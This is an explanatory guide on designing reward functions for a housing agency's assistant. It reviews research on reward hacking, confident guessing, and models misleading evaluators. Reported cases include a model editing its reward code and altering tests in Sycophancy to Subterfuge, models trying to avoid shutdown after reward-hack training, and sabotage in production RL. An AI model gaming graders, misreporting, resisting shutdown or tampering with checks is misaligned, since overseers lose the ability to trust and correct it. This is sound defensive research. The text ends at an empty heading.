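The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The earlier version was trained only on data about summaries, web answers and instructions. Its negative harmlessness imprint shows that it gave harmful text higher scores, although nobody had trained it to.

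In 26% of pairs, the later version gave the higher score to the text people had rejected. These errors included 18% of all pairs that the earlier version had also ranked wrongly, and 8% that it had ranked correctly before the new training reversed the ranking.

Many of these reversals probably reflect doubtful human choices. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both times, but in only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. The 26% is therefore not the share of cases in which the reward model favoured a harmful answer. The reward model is also small and old by current standards, and some feature labels changed when the researchers used a different language model to assign them.

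The agency could use the same regression to predict reversals on questions it hasn't tested. Suppose giving the steps a tenant asked for adds 0.45 to the score and warning of a danger adds 0.10. An answer with the steps and no warning would then score 0.35 higher than one with a warning and no steps, on any topic where the averages hold. The estimate becomes unreliable if two features almost always occur together, so Revel and colleagues removed features that overlapped too strongly with the others.

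### Letting the reward model find its own errors

People who write test answers tend to include the failures they already expect. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to search for other failures. To find good answers that score too low, REFORM uses a language model trained to write good answers. The model proposes several likely next words at each step, and REFORM favours the one that lowers the reward. The answer should stay good because the language model still proposes the words. REFORM searches in a similar way for bad answers that score too high.

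REFORM runs this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. It keeps only the new answers that reverse a ranking, adds them to the training data with the correct ranking, and retrains the reward model.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with a 7-billion-parameter model on two safety datasets. They measured accuracy on 512 unaltered pairs from each, then altered the answers by adding padding, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes, except for capitalisation. Their accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell slightly.

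| Dataset | Original reward model | After REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful–Harmless | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 68.75% | 67.01% |

The losses amount to about three and nine pairs out of 512. Both versions still ranked roughly a third of ordinary pairs incorrectly, which is the larger concern. REFORM made the reward models more resistant to certain disguises but did not make them more accurate on plain text.

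The method also finds errors without explaining them, and the researchers don't claim it finds every kind. They used a language model, Gemini, to check whether the generated answers were really good or bad, and suggest collecting human judgments in practice. Human judgments matter for the agency because Gemini may miss a wrong eviction deadline in a confident answer. If the agency uses an LLM judge it cannot retrain, it can still run a simpler search by generating many answers, having the housing lawyer check the highest-scoring ones, and revising the rubric.

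*ARES* (2026) searches for failures of the policy model and the reward model together, then retrains the reward model on what it finds. This helps identify the errors most likely to matter, because a harmful answer is more dangerous if the policy model writes it and the reward model scores it highly. After retraining, *ARES* also uses XSTest to check for needless refusals, since a reward model trained on many harmful examples may become too cautious.

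### Probing a customer's reward function

A company that sells fine-tuning may be unable to read a reward function that runs on the customer's server. It can still send answers to be scored. Bait, the defence that Huang and colleagues propose, mixes known-harmful answers into the policy model's own answers and compares the average rewards:

reward divergence = mean reward of the known-harmful answers − mean reward of the model's answers

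The customer doesn't know which answers are probes. If the divergence for a prompt is zero or positive, the service treats the reward as harmful and reverses the sign of every reward in the group. Training then discourages the answers the customer's function favoured. The service excludes the known-harmful answers from the update, so the model never trains on them.

Suppose a service sends the reward function 24 answers to one prompt, six of them known to be harmful. If the rewards for those six average 0.8 and the rewards for the other 18 average 0.3, the divergence is +0.5 and the service reverses the rewards. If the six average 0 and the others 0.6, the divergence is −0.6 and training continues normally.

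Throughout training, Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups scored by a harmful reward. It also raised false alarms, initially for about 75% of the groups scored by a benign reward. Early in training, almost all of the model's answers to the benign tasks were wrong and scored 0. The known-harmful answers also scored 0, so the divergence was zero, which triggered the alarm. These false alarms did little damage because reversing scores that are all 0 changes nothing. As the model improved, its own answers scored higher and false alarms became less common.

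The researchers mixed harmful training with three benign tasks: a card game, a simulated household and a simulated online shop. The table shows accuracy on each task and a judge's rating of the trained model's answers to harmful requests, where a lower rating means a safer answer.

| Benign task | Accuracy without Bait | Accuracy with Bait | Harm without Bait | Harm with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
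| Card game | 91.9 | 95.7 | 28.6 | 6.8 |
| Household | 50.1 | 49.1 | 59.4 | 14.5 |
| Online shop | 62.0 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 22.0 |

Bait barely reduced accuracy on the benign tasks. For the card game, it kept the harm rating at its level before training. Protection was weaker for the other two tasks and varied considerably between runs. Training took 3.8% longer and needed 46.7% more graphics memory, mainly because the service had to run a second model to write the harmful answers.

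Huang and colleagues tested Bait on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using their own system, not a commercial service. They also tested one way that a customer who knows about the defence could disguise a harmful reward. The disguise raised the share of missed groups to about 30%, but did not make the final model significantly more harmful when a quarter of each group was probes. Other disguises might work better. A provider would also have to guard the model that writes the harmful answers.

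False alarms could also do more damage with rewards like the agency's, whose graders give partial credit. The benign tasks in the experiment used rules that compared answers with a known solution, so harmless false alarms were common. But if the agency's policy model has early answers that score between 0.2 and 0.5, and the known-harmful ones average 0.4 because they are polite, a false alarm would reverse real differences in quality and train the model away from its best answers. A positive divergence also doesn't prove bad intent, because a rule that rewards only length will produce one whenever the harmful answers are longer.

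The agency can calculate the same figure without changing its training, and should do so for each question, as Bait does, because an overall average can hide questions where harmful answers score higher than useful ones. In the ranking test above, the divergence is +0.31 for the charcoal question and +0.14 for the notice to quit. The overall divergence is −0.13, because the harmful answers average 0.46 and the useful ones 0.59.

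### When the setting decides which model becomes harmful

These tests measure the reward on particular texts, but they can't predict how far a given model will move towards harmful answers. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) investigated this by using GRPO to train 11 chat models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model three times in three simulated settings.

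In every setting, an LLM judge predicted how satisfied the user would be, and that prediction was the reward. Half the users wanted encouragement for a harmful plan or agreement with their politics. The others preferred sound or balanced answers. The reward did not require harm, because a model could also please the first group through its tone or by asking about their situation. A second judge rated how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful plan or echoed the user's politics. The main measure was

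harm gap = rating for users who wanted encouragement − rating for other users

A large gap means the model learned to treat the two groups differently. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and the largest gap during training.

| Setting | Model's role | How the model could recognise the first group | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Therapist | Prompt describes their vulnerability | −0.84 |
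| General advice | Helpful chatbot | They write as if seeking approval | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Helpful assistant | They write as if committed to one side | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and more harmful in the other two. The political result is the least certain because leaving out one model could reduce the correlation to 0.12.

To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Giving the chatbot a therapist's role was enough to remove the positive correlation with model size. Adding descriptions of vulnerable users moved the result slightly further, but inconsistently. Larger models became safer, as in the therapy setting, only when the researchers also removed the difference in writing style. The likely explanation is that larger models respond better to a cautious role and to explicit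 signs of vulnerability, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a person's desire for approval.

Two 7-billion-parameter base models without safety training developed gaps in the therapy setting as large as those of the smallest chat models, so size alone did not provide the protection. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since it can reinforce only answers the model generates, and safety training makes harmful ones rare.

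The protection was hard to measure beforehand. Three Qwen models started with a gap of zero, but the 4-billion-parameter one ended up worse than two smaller Qwen models. Most public safety benchmarks didn't predict the results either. The clearest exception was a sycophancy test, where safer scores correlated with smaller gaps in the advice setting (−0.87) but not in the therapy setting.

A regression similar to the one for feature imprints measured how much the reward depended on harm. Among users who wanted encouragement, the harm rating alone explained 65% of the variation in reward for political questions, 29% for general advice and 5% for therapy. Warnings and refusals lowered the reward in all three settings. Asking the user questions raised it in the therapy and advice settings, so models there could increase their reward without causing harm. These figures describe only the answers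 the models wrote, so the therapy figure may be low because those models wrote fewer harmful answers.

The study's main weakness is its use of simulated users. Another language model's predictions of the same users' satisfaction agreed only moderately with the original rewards (rank correlation of 0.57). The harm ratings are more reliable because the second judge ranked 150 answers about as consistently as the three researchers did, although it rated advice as less harmful. The models are also small and several years old, so the direction of the effect could differ in current ones.

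The results give the agency reason to run its ranking test with the assistant's real instructions and several versions of each question. One tenant might ask what to do about a notice to quit, while another writes that the notice is surely safe to ignore. If the reward function scores the reassuring answer higher only for the second tenant, a test with neutral wording will miss this. Because the models' initial answers revealed so little, the agency should also do a short trial run with each base model it is considering and repeat the test on the resulting answers.

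## Rewards that pay for guessing and deceiving

A reward function can also teach a model to sound certain when it isn't. The simplest case is a question with one correct answer, such as how many days a tenant has to contest a notice to quit. Suppose the housing agency's grader gives 1 for the right number and 0 for a wrong number or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability c of being right, guessing scores c on average and admitting uncertainty scores 0, so guessing gets a higher average reward even when c is 1%.

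*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring of this kind is a main reason models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth uses an LLM judge, whose rubric may rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented details. Nature published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

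### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is familiar from school examinations, some of which subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), the expected reward for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the chosen level of confidence. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a threshold of 0.75, a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so answering "I don't know" is better.

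The agency's rewards run from 0 to 1, so it cannot subtract 3 points for a wrong answer. It can instead add 3 to every score and divide by 4, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. On this scale, the reward for admitting uncertainty always equals the threshold t. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for admitting uncertainty was an effective way to trade accuracy against false answers in several models.

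Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, so one model can serve different purposes. The agency might accept 60% confidence for a question about which office handles parking permits and require 95% for one about an eviction deadline.

### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

GRPO can erase the size of the penalty, just as it erases the size of a bonus. Suppose three answers in a group of four are "I don't know" and the last is wrong. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 3 or 9. If the last answer is right, it gets +1.73. When the model seldom answers, the average push towards answering is therefore 1.73c − 1.73(1 − c), where c is the probability that the answer is right. This is positive whenever c is above 0.5, so training applies a threshold of 0.5 even if the agency set one of 0.9. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both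 the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for groups that contain at most one attempted answer.

The cancellation matters because, according to *KARL* (2026), groups with only wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty have the most influence on when a model learns to abstain.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation to explain an earlier failure. Other researchers had put a threshold in each prompt and trained with the matching penalty, but the model behaved almost identically at every threshold. He and colleagues reproduced the failure and found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the penalty's size rarely affected the advantages.

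To fix this, they leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, so a penalty of 9 has more effect than one of 1. Because very large penalties then make training unstable, they also multiply the rewards by a factor that gradually falls to 1 − t by the end of training. At a threshold of 0.9, a right answer then scores 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

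He and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. When they raised the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still below the 90% requested, so an agency that promises tenants a certain accuracy would have to measure it rather than rely on the number in the prompt.

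### When the model stops answering

A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model decline to answer almost everything. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the model is right about 60% of the time. Answering every question then loses 0.6 points per question on average, so training pushes the model to answer less. Ideally, it would keep answering the questions it knows well. Che and colleagues show that it can stop answering those too, if its decision to answer depends partly on a tendency shared by all questions.

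The KL penalty pulls the model back only weakly once it has almost stopped answering. If a is the probability of answering, the gradients of the expected reward and the KL penalty both contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the model stops answering, the average reward rises from −0.6 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

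The proofs cover simplified models of the decision, and ordinary language models don't meet their assumptions. But in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty took no more than ten training steps to make the model stop answering questions it could still solve. The agency should therefore plot the share of questions answered alongside the reward, and include questions that the starting model reliably answers correctly.

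### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and state its confidence. A separate rule can then withhold answers below the threshold once the assistant is in use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already tested a reward of this kind:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the true chance of being right is c and the model states q, the expected reward works out as

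c² − (q − c)²

The model earns the most on average when its stated confidence, q, equals c, its chance of being right. If c is 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 and claiming certainty earns 0.20. When the model states its confidence honestly, it also earns more for answers that are more likely to be right. The reward needs the correctness term because calibration only measures whether stated confidence matches how often answers are right. Without that term, a model could get a perfect calibration score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

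Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also trained a version on mathematics. In the table, a calibration error of 0 means confidence matches accuracy.

| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, calibration reward |
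|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On unfamiliar datasets an error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradict each other. The agency would need to check calibration on its own tenants' questions before relying on a cut-off.

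### When the grader misses errors

All these rewards assume that the grader knows which answers are right. Suppose the agency uses a threshold of 0.75, with a penalty of 3, but its judge catches only half of the wrong answers and scores the rest as correct. A guess with a 60% chance of being right now earns

0.6 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2

The 0.6 comes from right answers, the 0.2 from errors the judge accepts, and the −0.6 from errors it penalises. The total is positive, so guessing again has a positive expected reward. If the judge catches a share d of errors, the confidence above which this happens falls from t to 1 − (1 − t)/d.

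| Share of errors caught | Guessing pays above a confidence of |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0 |

Judges miss some kinds of error more often than others, so a larger penalty may not make up for the errors they miss. Suppose the agency knows that its judge catches exactly half of all errors. It could raise the penalty to 7, which would restore the threshold of 0.75 if the judge missed errors at random. But the judge might catch 90% of clumsy errors and only 10% of invented citations in the correct format. Such a citation would then earn 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 on average, although it is always false, while an honest "I don't know" would earn 0. Training would make invented citations more common, and the judge would catch a smaller share of all errors.

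Calibration rewards have the same weakness. A judge that cannot check the truth rewards answers that seem right, and it rewards confidence that matches how often they seem right. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts all of its correct answers and half of its errors. The judge then marks 80% of answers correct, so the model gets the highest reward by stating 80% confidence.

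### Evidence that models learn to convince evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgments, by training 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

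For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. Paid evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. They had three minutes per story question and ten per program.

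After the model was trained, the share of its answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
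| Stories, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

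Later work has weakened the result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the stories during training. The policy model was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score its arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

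Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model with room for longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the stories made a large difference. But even without the stories, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so missing text alone does not explain the original decline.

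They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the other two models. In the programming task, the training code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the programming result. The original researchers defended the design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, saying that shortened texts are common in training and that people with little time can't check long documents either.

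The experiment is therefore weak evidence that well-run RLHF makes models misleading. It is more relevant to an agency whose judge can't look up regulations, because that judge lacks the source text, just like the reward models that never saw the stories.

### Whether cheating spreads

A model that learns to exploit one grader may behave badly elsewhere. In a limited example from the study by Wen and colleagues, a model rewarded for passing two known tests also produced incorrect programs that passed tests evaluators wrote later. Wang and colleagues suggest a broader mechanism, in which the model learns to treat satisfying the evaluator as separate from its assigned task.

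Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested how far this can go by rewarding a model for increasingly serious kinds of cheating, from agreeing with a user's politics to falsely marking tasks as complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered tests that could have revealed the change. A model without this training never raised its reward this way in 100,000 trials. The cheating did spread to the reward code, but rarely, and, as Wen and colleagues point out, the experiment used rewards designed to be exploited and let the model reason in private.

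*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, trained models to imitate milder cheating, using about a thousand examples of answers that exploit a grader on harmless tasks such as writing a poem. The models then exploited graders in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also sometimes gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down. Because the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, the study shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often an ordinary reward function would teach it to.

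In a more realistic test, described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks the company actually uses. The model learned to cheat and also attempted sabotage in other tasks. When the training instructions said that exploiting the grader was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. How much other misconduct follows from learning to cheat therefore depends partly on how the instructions present the cheating.

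None of these studies tested a model whose only fault was inventing paragraph numbers in letters to tenants, so they do not give the agency a reliable estimate of the risk. They are still a reason to test its assistant on tasks outside housing advice if the agency finds systematic cheating during training.

### Misleading answers and intent

A misleading answer to a tenant is not by itself evidence that the model meant to mislead. The model may have learned a false rule, or it may produce citations because training made that format more common. Wen and colleagues use "unintended" to mean that the developers didn't intend the behaviour in their study, whether or not the model did.

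The criticism of that study makes intent even less likely, because in most cases the model had not seen the part of the story that contained the answer. Its invented quotations in those cases may still have been bluffs, but they were not hiding a correct answer it had read.

Evidence of intent has to show that the model had the relevant information and that its behaviour depended on whether anyone could check. The agency could ask the same question twice, telling the model once that a lawyer will verify every citation and once that nobody will. If the model admits uncertainty in the first case and invents a paragraph in the second, ignorance alone can't explain the difference. It would also be informative if the model privately rated its confidence at 10% for a rule that the letter states as fact. Even with both results, the model might only have learned a cautious style for prompts that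 mention lawyers.

Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's activations, but it did little better than chance on the models from their study. In earlier work, a similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. Perhaps the models in the new study contained no comparable signal of deception, or perhaps the detector measured the wrong one.

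The distinction matters less for designing the reward function than for deciding whether to trust the model. A tenant can lose their home because of an invented deadline, so the agency has to stop rewarding invented deadlines, whatever produces them.

### Removing the incentive

The agency should first give credit for admitting uncertainty, with the amount based on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories for longer answers. For example, a letter may give the correct deadline but express uncertainty about the form. The agency can divide such a letter into separate claims and apply the penalty to each, so that the model earns points for correct claims without being penalized for admitting uncertainty about others. The admission should also tell the tenant where to get the answer, because otherwise the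 model could earn the credit with a stock phrase.

The judge also needs evidence to recognise errors. The agency can show the judge the relevant regulations and require the model to quote the passage it relies on. Once code has confirmed the quotation, the judge only has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. Before training, the agency should check that nothing gets cut off. Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of each programming problem and looked for it in the shortened text.

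Some errors will still get past the judge, so experts with more time than the judge or an ordinary reader should review a random sample of answers. They should not see the judge's scores or know which version of the model wrote each answer. Suppose the housing lawyer checks 300 answers, finds 60 wrong, and then learns that the judge caught 30 of those. The estimated share of errors caught is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 63%. If guessing was meant to raise the expected reward only above a confidence of 0.75, the actual threshold could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.60. That whole range is below 0.75, so the sample is large enough to show that the reward encourages guessing, but it is too small to set a corrected penalty precisely.

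If the lawyer reviews new answers during training and finds that the judge is catching a smaller share of the errors, the model may be getting better at producing errors the judge accepts.

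## Spotting reward hacking during training

The housing lawyer's samples can reveal that the judge is missing more errors, which the training chart can't show because it plots only the average reward. If the average rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the curve looks the same whether the answers improved by 0.15 or became worse by 0.05 while the model learned to gain another 0.20 from errors the judge misses.

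To tell these cases apart, the agency needs a second quality score that is not used in training. At regular intervals, it saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and has the copy answer a fixed set of questions kept out of training. It scores the answers by an independent method and plots the result beside the proxy reward. If both rise, the model is probably improving. If the reward keeps rising while the second score falls, training has begun to reward something other than quality.

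### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

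For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it fades. The score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Whatever the values of α and β, the formula puts the point at which the whole gain has disappeared at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A run twice as long as the best one would therefore lose about 39% of the gain.

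Larger proxy models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty only stopped the model earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The gold scores came from another reward model rather than from people, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where human approval would peak.

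### Choosing the withheld score

LLM judges with rubrics produce the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also graded the model's answers to a separate medical benchmark with both the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the training questions, reward averaged 98% over the last 200 of 600 steps, so the training chart looked almost perfect.

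A gap between two judges' scores is weak evidence of reward hacking, because one judge may consistently score higher. Yang and colleagues therefore look for one judge's scores rising while the other's fall, which a constant difference can't cause. The stronger judge's errors could still change along with the model's style, so someone also has to read the answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three leading models as the independent check. They measured how often all three models rejected a rubric criterion that the training judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In all four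 runs, the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

Using a better judge will not reveal a fault in the rubric itself. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria written by practising doctors and kept out of training. The same judge applied both sets, so the difference came from the criteria. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

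Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel compare answers without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers for 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

The agency's withheld score should therefore use a different judge and different criteria. For instance, the lawyer could check whether a tenant who followed the letter would meet the deadline and send the right form. The score also has to come from a different source than the reward, unlike the user ratings in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

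One training signal requires no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the model's system prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. This measure closely tracked the panel's rubric score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. However, it kept improving until the end of the medical run in which the panel, when judging without the rubric, preferred the starting model. It can therefore help developers decide when to stop training on a rubric, but not whether the rubric is good.

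### Reward hacking with a known cause

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which features the judge overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the formula

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

An LLM judge with a rubric gave the clean score. A second judge set the bonus to 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a blessing or reassuring tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed structure. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench), with one feature per run. The clean score is only an estimate of quality. In a small sample, it differed from scores given by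 two of the researchers by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

CHERRL defines the onset of hacking by two signals that must appear together. One is the reward gap, the average reward minus the average clean score. Because the bonus is worth 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of answers earned it. The other is shortcut prevalence, the share of top-scoring answers in which a text search finds the feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalence of 15% to 30%. For each pair, they recorded the first step at which both signals passed their thresholds, and took the most common step as the onset.

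Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The last two columns of the table compare the models that hacked the reward with models trained on the clean score alone, using IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Score after hacking | Score with clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
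| Medicine | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

All six hacked models scored lower than the cleanly trained ones. But the medical models that learned the tone and the words still scored above the starting model's 42.8, so a team that only compared scores before and after training would have considered those runs successful. Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, was also unreliable for detecting reward hacking. The self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5 on it, compared with 8.5 after clean training, perhaps because the benchmark's LLM judge gives higher scores to similar habits.

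The model did not exploit the bonus for tone on the instruction task or the bonus for structure on the medical task. The researchers suspect that these features are so rare in such answers that the model seldom produced them, which left training little to reinforce. The model might have exploited the bonuses with longer training, so a run without visible hacking doesn't prove that the reward is sound.

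### How soon a shortcut appears and how fast it spreads

Wang, Hao and colleagues call the ease with which a model finds a shortcut its discoverability. They relate it to an odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers ÷ odds of the feature in other answers

If 10 of 100 good answers contain the feature and 5 of 100 poor ones do, the ratio is (10/90) ÷ (5/95), or about 2.1. A ratio above 1 means that good answers contain the feature more often than poor ones, so training for quality also makes the feature more common. In the six runs, features mostly appeared later when their ratios were lower. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and took longest to appear.

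Six runs are weak evidence for this explanation. The researchers repeated two of them, the one on words in medicine and the one on structure in instructions, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They report that the relationship held, but their figures show the opposite: at both bonus sizes, the words had the lower odds ratio but the earlier onset. Because the two runs used different tasks, this comparison doesn't refute the explanation either.

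The repeated runs are better evidence of how the size of a bias affects hacking. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of hacking from step 133 to step 70 for the words, and from step 316 to step 262 for the structure. The smaller bias delayed hacking but did not prevent it, as expected given GRPO's normalisation.

Exploitability is how fast a shortcut spreads once the model has found it. With the standard bonus, the prevalence of the rewarded words in medicine rose from 20% to 60% between steps 93 and 111. The fixed structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the words every time but the structure only 66% of the time, so the structure plausibly spread more slowly because it was harder to produce. An agency that checks its model every 100 steps could find no shortcut at one check and a dominant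 one at the next.

### An agent that reads the logs

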